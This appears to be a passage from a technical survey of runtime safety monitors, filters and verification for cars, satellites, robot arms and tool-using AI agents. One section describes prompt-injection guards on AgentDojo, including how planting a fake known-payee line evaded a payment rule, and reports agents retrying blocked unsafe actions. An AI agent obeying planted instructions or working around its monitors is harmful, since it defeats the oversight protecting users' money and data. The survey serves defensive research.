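A worst-case filter has difficulty with a person crossing the road because it assumes that the person might make any possible movement at any moment and that the car will learn nothing by watching. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, studies a belief-space safety filter, which accounts for the car's current beliefs and how they will change.

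In the simulation, the car must infer whether the person is walking or riding a Segway, and which of nine places they are heading for. It updates the probability of each possibility as the person moves, and drops those that become too unlikely. For walking versus riding, the threshold is 20%. The filter then protects against the worst movement that the remaining possibilities allow. Its value function has 18 variables because it depends on these probabilities as well as on positions and speeds.

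Hu ran 1,000 trials against an opponent trained to cause failures. With the belief-space filter, the car stayed safe in 94.3% of trials and completed its task in 99.8%. With a filter that used only the physical state, it stayed safe in 77.7% and completed its task in 37.6%. The physical-state filter was thus both more cautious and less safe. The study doesn't isolate the reason, but a worst-case filter guarantees safety only inside its safe set, which may be very small when the assumed opponent can do almost anything.

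The belief-space filter has its own weakness, which the opponent learned to exploit by moving ambiguously. If the car rules out a possibility too early, the person may do something the filter no longer protects against. Hu calls this an inference failure and distinguishes it from errors in the filter's neural network.

Hu simulated 20,000 runs, of which 438 were unsafe, and used Lin and Bansal's method from the section on statistical guarantees to certify with 99.999% confidence that at least 97.34% of runs are safe. Inference failed in 475 runs, 338 of which were unsafe. Only 100 of the other 19,525 runs were unsafe. Requiring a higher learned safety value raised the certified figure to 98.7%, but also excluded states in which the inference worked well.

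The alternative is to exclude only the states in which the inference is likely to fail. To recognise those states, Hu trained a classifier on a million simulated starting states. It rejected 4.67% of test states. In a rejected state, the car would hand control to a human driver or to a more cautious filter. Of 20,000 runs from the accepted states, 107 were unsafe, which certifies a safety level of 99.21%. Inference had failed in 101 of those 107 runs, so a better classifier could raise the safety level further.

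The 97.34% and the 99.21% apply to different sets of starting states, so part of the improvement comes from leaving out difficult cases. At the same certified safety level, which is the fairer comparison, the new method rejected fewer starting states than the standard one. The certification took no additional runs, but training the classifier took a million. The guarantee covers only the one opponent used in the tests, and it assumes that the filter's interventions don't change how people behave.

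### How often guards block AI agents needlessly

An AI agent that reads email and moves money needs a monitor too, because an attacker can plant instructions in the text it reads. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) wrote five general rules, such as requiring approval before any payment or deletion, and checked them against recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark for such attacks. At least one rule fired in 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also in 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). In the banking tasks, at least one rule fired in 97.4% of the successful attacks and 79.2% of the harmless runs.

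The rules were this crude because the recordings contained no approvals, so every payment looked unapproved. Paying bills is a large part of a banking agent's work. A more specific rule fires only if the payee never appeared in the account's earlier records. Compared with the original payment rule, it reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless banking runs (from 11 to 6 of only 25 runs), but also lowered the detection rate from 79.2% to 70.0%. A comparison over 700 harmless runs by various models confirmed the reduction in false alarms.

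The specific rule also introduced a new weakness that attackers could exploit. In 94% of the runs it had flagged, planting a single line that listed the attacker as a known payee stopped the rule from raising an alarm. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by trusting only records that the agent itself had looked up, with no change in detection or false alarms.

Even the improved rule would be hard to use in practice. By the odds formula, an alarm multiplies the odds that a run is an attack by 70/24, or about 2.9. If one run in 1,000 is an attack, only about 1 alarm in 340 is real. These rates are also only a proxy for the effects of real blocking, because no agent was running during the replay to react to a block.

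### The best trade-off for one decision

A guard can always miss fewer dangers by blocking more. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, describes the limit of this trade-off for a single decision. For each acceptable miss rate $\beta$, there is a lowest possible rate of false blocks:

$$B^*(\beta) = \min \big\{ P(\text{block} \mid \text{safe}) \ :\ P(\text{allow} \mid \text{dangerous}) \le \beta \big\}.$$

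The minimum is over all rules that use the information available before the decision, including rules that decide partly at random. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the best rule starts with the cases that are most typical of danger relative to safety. Suppose a guard's score has three levels:

| Score | Share of dangerous actions | Share of safe actions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
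| High | 80% | 2% | 40 |
| Medium | 15% | 13% | 1.2 |
| Low | 5% | 85% | 0.06 |

Blocking only actions with high scores misses 20% of dangerous actions and blocks 2% of safe ones. Blocking medium scores as well misses 5% and blocks 15% of safe actions. To miss only 1%, the guard must also block four-fifths of low-scoring actions at random, which raises the share of safe actions blocked to 83%. No other rule based on the same score can block fewer safe actions at that miss rate. Doing better requires new information, such as whether the payee is known.

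Real guards often block many harmless actions in order to miss few harmful ones. Ray tested 23 language models as judges of 132 AgentDojo instructions, 35 of them harmful. With a conformal threshold meant to limit misses to 10%, one of the better judges missed 1% of the harmful instructions but blocked 78% of the harmless ones. With a 5% limit, every judge blocked every instruction. The sample size alone explains this, because a 5% limit needs at least 19 harmful calibration examples and the half of the data used for calibration contained only 17 or 18. Longer tasks need more examples. If an agent takes ten steps and the tester divides the 5% equally among them, each step gets a limit of 0.5%, which needs at least 199 harmful examples.

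### When blocking changes what happens next

The curve applies to a single decision whose circumstances don't depend on the guard. After a block, though, an agent may give up, find a safe alternative or try something worse. In Ray's example, two agents behave identically until they are blocked. Then one stops and the other proposes a new harmful action. Stopping the first agent takes one block and stopping the second takes two, but recordings of unguarded runs can't show which agent the guard is monitoring.

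If the possible reactions and their probabilities are known, the best policy can be computed by working backwards from the end of the task, much as for ACAS X. The guard should block an action if

$$\lambda p - w(1-p) \ \ge\ \Gamma,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the action is dangerous, $\lambda$ the cost of allowing a dangerous action, $w$ the cost of blocking a safe one, and $\Gamma$ the expected future cost after a block minus that after permission. With $\lambda = 99$, $w = 1$ and no effect on the future, the guard blocks at probabilities of 1% or more. If a block leads to further trouble that costs 1, the threshold rises to 2%. If a block tends to end an attack and saves 0.5, it falls to 0.5%.

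For real agents nobody knows $\Gamma$, so testers have to run the agent with the guard in place. Ray did this with a small language model as the agent and two others as guards, for 949 runs each:

| Guard | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45 | 25.4% |
| Lighter | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| Stricter | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The stricter guard blocked more than three-quarters of all calls and prevented most attacks, while task completion fell by less than a third. The lighter guard's effect on attacks could be due to chance. In a separate comparison of 389 matched runs, 29 attacks succeeded only without the lighter guard, and 22 succeeded only with it. Ray takes this as evidence that blocking leads agents to try other actions, some of which result in a successful attack.

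How an agent reacts also depends on what it learns from the block. Zheng and colleagues blocked agents whose planned action had become unsafe and recorded how many tried it again. When the agents learned only that the record had changed and got a possibly outdated copy, 48.2% tried the unsafe action again. With an up-to-date copy, 26.6% did. The figure dropped to 5.2% when they also learned that a safety condition had failed, and to 1.6% when they learned which one.

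## Combining tests and proofs into one safety argument

A proof can show that the braking car's monitor never raises its alarm too late, provided that the brakes always deliver at least 4 m/s² and the camera measures the distance correctly. Tests can show how often those two conditions hold. A safety argument for a real car needs both, and the following order avoids wasted work:

1. Search for a failure. A counterexample usually takes little computation, and there is no point in attempting a proof until somebody has fixed the fault it exposes.
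2. Prove what the model allows. An unsuccessful search leaves most states untried, and a proof covers them.
3. Test the assumptions of the proof. Engineers can measure braking on an empty track, and the results stay valid when somebody retrains the main controller.
4. Watch the assumptions in operation, because tyres wear and the weather changes after the tests end.

Engineers can find problems in later steps that require them to repeat earlier ones. If track tests show that the brakes sometimes deliver only 3 m/s², the engineers have to repeat the proof with that value, which increases the alarm distance at 20 m/s from 60 m to 77 m. Zheng and colleagues likewise want engineers to use formal constraints to guide tests, and to use counterexamples from tests to refine what they try to prove.

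### Training a certificate against a verifier

The first two steps can run as an automatic loop. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, describe the usual form. A learner trains a certificate, such as a barrier function, together with a controller. A verifier then looks for a state in which the certificate breaks one of its conditions. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to the training data and trains again. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no such state exists or when time runs out.

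Suppose the learner proposes certificates of the form $B(d,v) = v^2/c - d$ for the braking car and has to choose $c$. While the car brakes at $a$, $B$ changes at the rate $v(1 - 2a/c)$, which must never be positive. The learner picks $c = 10$ from ordinary drives with braking of 5 m/s². The verifier checks all braking rates between 4 and 6 m/s² and returns a counterexample with $a = 4$. The learner lowers $c$ to 8, and the verifier proves the new certificate. If the verifier had returned $a = 4.5$ instead of the worst violation, the learner might have chosen $c = 9$, which still fails at $a = 4$, and needed another round.

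The loop can end successfully without producing a useful certificate. The fully connected networks that Li and colleagues trained this way passed verification only because they rejected every action, so engineers should also check how large the verified safe set is.

### Letting reachable sets direct a search

A proof method can also narrow a search by ruling out cases that need not be checked. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) applies this idea to control programs with several branches. A program with four branches that runs ten times in a row can follow about a million sequences of branches, far too many to search one by one.

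RampoNN first calculates the range of commands that each branch can produce. It then takes the beginning of a sequence and calculates bounds on the robustness value of every run that starts this way. If the lower bound is positive, all these runs are safe, and the tool discards every sequence with that beginning. If the bounds have opposite signs, it extends the beginning by one step and recalculates them. An ordinary falsification tool then searches the remaining sequences.

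In one example, a throttle controller had to keep a vehicle below 100 mph or its engine below 4,300 rpm for 30 seconds. The first version of the program had no branches, and the analysis tool RampoNN found a violation in 40 seconds. The developer added a branch for speeds above 80 mph. The next analysis found a new violation after about a minute, caused by the switch to that branch. RampoNN analysed the third version, which had four branches, for 17 minutes and found no violations.

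That last result is only partly a proof, because for a few sequences the only evidence is an unsuccessful search by the tool. The proofs also apply to a neural network that imitates the engine, and Tsujio and colleagues assume a limit on the network's error instead of measuring it.

The method saves time only if the calculated ranges are tight. In a simpler water tank problem, the reachable sets calculated for ordinary ReLU networks were 4 to 220 times as large as the sets found by sampling. Tsujio and colleagues use networks built from Bernstein polynomials, which are easier to bound, and the reachable sets for these networks were 1.9 to 2.7 times as large. A version of the tool with ReLU networks could rule out almost nothing and reached the three-hour time limit.

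### Adding up the evidence for an emergency brake

Different parts of a system often need different kinds of evidence. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz et al., 2025) presents a tool that combines proofs, simulations and stated assumptions about components into one probability for the whole system. Its main example is a car that must stay more than 5 m behind the car in front, at speeds of up to 5.4 m/s.

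Three sensors measure the gap, and the car uses the median of their readings. The radar's maker guarantees an error of at most 0.1 m if the car in front is at least 1.8 m wide. The laser's maker guarantees the same if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. When both guarantees apply, two of the three readings are within 0.1 m of the true gap, so the median is too, whatever the camera reports. Vin and colleagues proved this in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The proof covers about 35% of the scenes, so all eight hours of simulation could go to the other 65%.

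| Part | Evidence | Works in at least |
|---|---|---|
| Distance estimate | proof for some scenes, simulation for the rest | 95.59% |
| Speedometer | assumption | 100% |
| Command to brake when too close | proof | 100% |
| Brakes | assumption | 99.00% |
| Whole car | proof that combines the other rows | 94.59% |

The first figure comes from 5,519 scenes. Simulations of 3,643 scenes produced 197 failures. The tool counted the other 1,876 as successes without simulating them, because the proof covers them. This gives 5,322 successes, or 96.4%, which supports a success rate of at least 95.59% with 99.9% confidence.

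The car can fail only if at least one part fails, so its failure probability is at most the sum of the parts' failure probabilities, here 4.41% and 1.00%. Written in terms of success, the rule is

$$P(\text{all work}) \ \ge\ p_1 + p_2 - 1 = 0.9559 + 0.9900 - 1 = 0.9459.$$

The bound holds even if the parts tend to fail together, for example because rain affects both the laser and the brakes, but it weakens with every uncertain part. If ten parts each work in 99% of cases, the bound only guarantees that all ten work together in at least 90% of cases. The confidence levels for the two parts are multiplied, $0.999 \times 0.999 \approx 0.998$, which does require the evidence for the two parts to be independent.

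Eight hours of simulation without the sensor makers' guarantees gave a bound of 91.55%, while the tool had a better bound after 15 minutes when it used them. The baseline also treats the controller and the brakes separately and simulates only the distance estimate, although Vin and colleagues present it as testing the system as a whole. Both bounds count every error above 0.1 m as a failure, even if the car keeps its distance. Counting how often the simulated car came too close might have given a better bound than either.

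Their second example, a drone that flies along a wall in the wind, is a fairer comparison. The baseline simulated 1,752 whole flights without a failure, which supports a success rate of at least 99.61%. The combined method used a proof to cover 53% of the scenes and ran 1,738 simulations of the others without a failure, which supports at least 99.81%. Because the proof covered about half the scenes, it roughly halved the upper bound on the failure rate, from 0.39% to 0.19%, with about the same amount of testing.

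A person took a long time to write the proofs for the car, while the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the statements to prove and Lean checks the proofs, so Lean would have rejected a mistaken proof before it could lead to a false guarantee. A false sensor guarantee would do more damage than a mistake by the AI, because no step in the argument tests that guarantee.

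### How a proof reduces the testing needed

A proof can also count as evidence before testing starts. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only those beliefs about a system that the evidence justifies, and the calculation assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose an assessor has reviewed a monitor's proof and its assumptions and believes with probability $\theta$ that the monitor never fails in operation. The tests are meant to show that its failure rate is at most $p$. In the worst case, a monitor that does fail has a rate only just above $p$, since higher rates are easier to detect. After $n$ independent tests without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most $p$ is

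$$\frac{\theta}{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and 95% confidence, this gives:

| Belief that the monitor never fails | Tests needed, all without a failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2,943 |
| 80% | 1,558 |
| 90% | 747 |
| 95% | 0 |

The zero-failure bound, which ignores the proof, requires 2,995 tests. An assessor who starts out 90% sure of the proof needs only a quarter as many, and one who starts out 95% sure needs none, as the last row shows. The method is risky because its result depends heavily on a judgement about whether the proof's assumptions hold in the real world.

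The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) drop this assumption when assessing a nuclear plant's protection system, and conclude that assuming independence can make such assessments extremely optimistic. Suppose a monitor fails in 2 of every 1,000 tests. If its failures are independent, it has a 0.25% chance of passing 2,995 tests in a row. If the failures come in runs of 100 on average, as they might in a long stretch of fog, the chance is 94%.

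*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that successful tests can even lower an assessor's confidence when the initial evidence is weak. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a monitor is good, meaning that it fails each test independently with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Otherwise it is bad and has a failure rate of 1 in 500, but the tests are so alike that it passes either all of them or none. After 10,000 passes, the probability that the monitor is good has dropped to 77%, and after 50,000 it is 6%. A good monitor would probably have failed by then, while the bad one has a 99.8% chance of passing any number of tests. A credible proof that the monitor never fails prevents this loss of confidence, because such a monitor is also certain to pass every test.

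*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a 1997 rule by Littlewood and Wright for continuing after a test fails and engineers repair the monitor. The assessor keeps both the failure and the earlier successes in the count and assumes that the repair changed nothing. This is more cautious than restarting the count from zero, which engineers are tempted to do. Suppose the assessor initially considers every failure rate equally likely and wants a 95% probability that the next 100 runs go well. This takes 1,899 tests if none fails, and 3,849 in total if one does. If the failure came in test 1,000, restarting from zero would have meant stopping after 2,899.

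### The gap between model and world

In *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019) name three assumptions behind most proofs about vehicles. The first is that the system knows where all relevant objects are, to within a known error. The second is that the designer knows every action the vehicle and the others around it might take. The third is that the equations of motion predict the effects of those actions accurately enough. For the braking car, the first fails if the camera overlooks the obstacle, the second if the obstacle is a parked car that starts to reverse, and the third if the road is wet.

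Their example is a car approaching a stop sign. A proved rule lets it accelerate only if

$$2b\,s \ \ge\ v^2 + (A+b)(A\varepsilon^2 + 2\varepsilon v),$$

where $s$ is the distance to the sign, $b$ the braking, $A$ the acceleration and $\varepsilon$ the time between decisions. With $b = 5$ m/s², $A = 2$ m/s² and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ s, a car at 20 m/s may accelerate until it is 42.8 m from the sign. If it does so on a wet road where it brakes at only 3 m/s², it passes the sign at about 13 m/s. The theorem is still true, but it does not apply to this road.

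Engineers can measure the gap by comparing the model with recordings of the real vehicle. They give the model the recorded starting state and commands, calculate all the motions it allows, and check whether the recorded motion is among them. A single recording outside that set disproves the assumption. If 2,995 randomly chosen brakings all reach at least 4 m/s², the zero-failure bound gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 fall short. The complete argument then supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 brakings rather than zero, even though the proof itself has no exceptions.

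The comparison has to measure what the proof assumes. If the proof requires every camera error to stay below 1 m, an average error of 0.2 m doesn't show that the requirement is met. To know the true distance, the tester also needs a more accurate reference than the vehicle's own instrument, such as a surveyed track. Replacing the vehicle with a second simulator would add that simulator's own artefacts to the comparison. Measurements from a dry summer do not show how often the assumption will fail in winter. In the driving experiment from the first section, all 12 failures that remained despite a proof came from perception errors larger than the proof allowed for.

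Fulton and colleagues reject a purely statistical case for safety because it needs an unrealistic amount of driving, and even a slight modification means starting again. Instead, they want the system to check its modelling assumptions continually. When it finds a mismatch, it should learn a better model and derive new, proved control rules from it. They have so far tried this only in exploratory experiments.

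### Monitors for the assumptions

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, propose giving each assumption its own monitor, which estimates the probability that the assumption currently holds. They explain the idea with an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. Reachability analysis proved its model safe under six assumptions:

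| Assumption | When it matters |
|---|---|
| The vehicle is in a state the analysis covered | always |
| It moves as the model predicts | always |
| Its errors in locating the pipeline stay within limits | always |
| It has not overlooked an obstacle | when it reports no obstacle |
| A reported obstacle really exists | when it reports an obstacle |
| Its error in the obstacle's distance stays within a limit | when it reports an obstacle |

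(The paper's formula swaps the fourth and fifth rows, which contradicts the paper's explanation.) Ignoring assumptions that don't currently matter avoids some needless alarms. The proof stays valid as long as all the relevant assumptions hold, so the probability that they all hold is a lower limit on the probability that the vehicle is safe.

Calculating that probability is difficult because the assumptions are related. Murky water, for instance, could make the vehicle overlook one obstacle and misjudge the distance of another. If four assumptions each have a 97% probability of holding, the probability that all four hold is at least 88%, and up to 97% if they always fail together. Ruchkin and colleagues plan to learn such dependencies from simulations and training data. Their position paper contains no experimental results.

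### Checking a certificate a few seconds ahead

Some learned certificates are too complex to verify over the whole state space. Henzinger and colleagues therefore verify them during operation, and only for the states the system could soon reach. A grid over six variables can need $10^{12}$ points, but a single path through the same space needs only about 100.

At each step, the monitor over-approximates the region of states the system can reach within a fixed time, using known limits on the commands but no knowledge of the controller. If this region contains an unsafe state, the monitor checks the certificate's conditions on the part of the certificate's boundary inside the region. If any condition fails, the monitor calls the fallback.

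The monitor has to verify further ahead than the time $h$ that the fallback needs. If it checks every $\varepsilon$ seconds and each calculation takes up to $\varepsilon$ seconds, a result can be up to $2\varepsilon$ seconds old before the next one replaces it, so the monitor has to verify $h + 2\varepsilon$ seconds ahead. If the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the braking car takes 5.5 seconds, including the delay, to stop from 20 m/s. With ten checks a second, its monitor would have to verify 5.7 seconds ahead.

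Henzinger and colleagues tested this on a simulated satellite that approaches another one and issues a command every 0.1 seconds. For one certificate, a network with eight layers of 16 neurons, verification in advance had not finished after two hours. The runtime checks took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when looking 20 seconds ahead, and showed that the certificate was invalid. The monitor raised an alarm in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 164 when it looked 20 seconds ahead.

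Some of those 164 alarms were probably unnecessary, because the region grows with the time horizon and the satellite may never enter the part where the certificate fails. The calculation also relies on a model of the satellite's motion, so it can miss a danger if the model is wrong.

### Tests that can run for as long as the system does

A test without a model can reveal such errors. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) checks a certificate using only the states the system visits. The certificate is a function $B$ for a system with random disturbances. It must never be negative, must be at least 1 in unsafe states, and must not increase on average as the system moves. If these conditions hold, a system that starts where $B = 0.03$ has at most a 3% chance of ever becoming unsafe.

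Their test works like a series of bets that $B$ will rise. It starts with a stake of $M_0 = 1$, and after each step it updates the stake to

$$M_{t+1} = M_t\,\big(1 + \lambda_t\,[B(x_{t+1}) - B(x_t)]\big),$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet, which the monitor must choose before it sees the next state. If the certificate is valid, these bets make no profit on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the stake ever reaches $1/\alpha$ to at most $\alpha$. For a false alarm limit of 5%, the monitor raises the alarm when the stake reaches 20. The limit holds however long the run lasts, whereas an ordinary test with a 5% error rate, repeated at every step, would get a new chance of a false alarm each time.

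The simplest way to bet is to set $\lambda_t = 1/B(x_t)$, which makes the stake equal to the current value of $B$ divided by its starting value. If $B$ starts at 0.03, the alarm then goes off when it reaches 0.6, but if it starts at 0.1, it has to reach 2. Cao and colleagues instead increase the bets when $B$ has recently risen and stop betting when it has been falling. In one system with a valid certificate, the highest alarm rate across 1,000 starting states was 0.9% with adaptive bets and 4.8% with simple ones. In two systems with invalid certificates, the alarm rate exceeded 5% for about 80% of the starting states with adaptive bets, and for 18% and 24% with simple ones.

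These alarms indicate a broken certificate, which can occur while the system remains safe. In one of the two systems, an added disturbance invalidated the certificate and the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, but none of the runs became unsafe.

Cao and colleagues also tested the method on a robot arm controlled by a large vision and language model. They introduced faults, such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand, into 180 runs. An alarm stopped the arm and locked its brakes.

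| Out of 180 runs | No stop | Stop at the alarm | After correcting the model's commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm left its permitted space | 83 | 19 | 1 |
| Robot completed its task | 12 | 10 | 101 |

In some of the 19 remaining cases, the arm left its permitted space within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up. For this experiment, the researchers lowered the alarm threshold early in each run, which raises the limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With the standard threshold, the arm left the permitted space in 40 runs. No fault-free run triggered an alarm.

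The false alarm limit applies to each run separately. An operator who wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm in 1,000 runs has to limit each run to a 0.005% chance. The stake then has to reach 20,000 instead of 20, so real faults take longer to detect.

### From a verified design to the code that runs

All of this evidence concerns a monitor's design, but the vehicle runs a compiled program. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents CopilotVerifier, a tool that checks the translation from design to program. NASA and others write monitors in Copilot, a language that describes how streams of sensor values lead to alarms. A compiler turns each description into C code, and CopilotVerifier then tries to prove that this particular C program behaves exactly like the description.

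The proof uses bisimulation, which matches the states of the two programs step by step. For example, a thermostat might average the last five temperatures and turn on the heating when the average is below 18 degrees. The description refers to a stream of temperatures, and the C program stores the last five in an array. The tool proves that the array matches the stream at the start, and that if the two match before a step, they still match after it and both programs trigger the same actions. By induction, the programs agree for as long as they run.

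Tests of the tool on Copilot's own examples exposed several compiler bugs, including unsafe use of memory. Another bug made the C code for the sign of a number return 1 for zero, where the description required 0. A monitor that used this function to detect a shrinking gap could have raised a false alarm when the gap was constant. The researchers also verified a monitor that detects when a drone comes too close to other aircraft, and the main step of that proof took less than a second. At NASA's Langley Research Center, drones have flown with verified monitors that warn of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The team combined the proof with randomised tests of the monitors' running time and memory use.

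The proof does not cover everything between the description and the vehicle. It assumes that the C compiler Clang, a model of Clang's output, and the tool's interpretation of Copilot are correct. It applies to code compiled with the lowest optimisation setting, though engineers may use a higher one for the final program. For decimal numbers, the tool checks only that both programs perform the same operations in the same order, so rounding errors can still change a verdict close to the threshold. The proof also cannot detect errors in the description. If the braking car's alarm distance should be 77 m but the description contains 60 m, the verified code will raise the alarm at 60 m.

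In civil aviation, a proof like this can count towards certification. Scott and colleagues point to DO-333, the official guidance on using formal methods as evidence. They also note that the traditional approach, which derives tests from detailed requirements, cannot assure components built with machine learning. This is a good reason to put a small conventional monitor in charge of a learned controller, but a learned monitor would have the same problem.

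An auditor also has to be able to follow the argument. CopilotVerifier can list every statement it proved, each with an explanation in words, and engineers can arrange the statements in a diagram that breaks each claim down into smaller ones and records the assumptions. Auditors have not yet been convinced by the format, and Scott and colleagues plan to develop it further with them.
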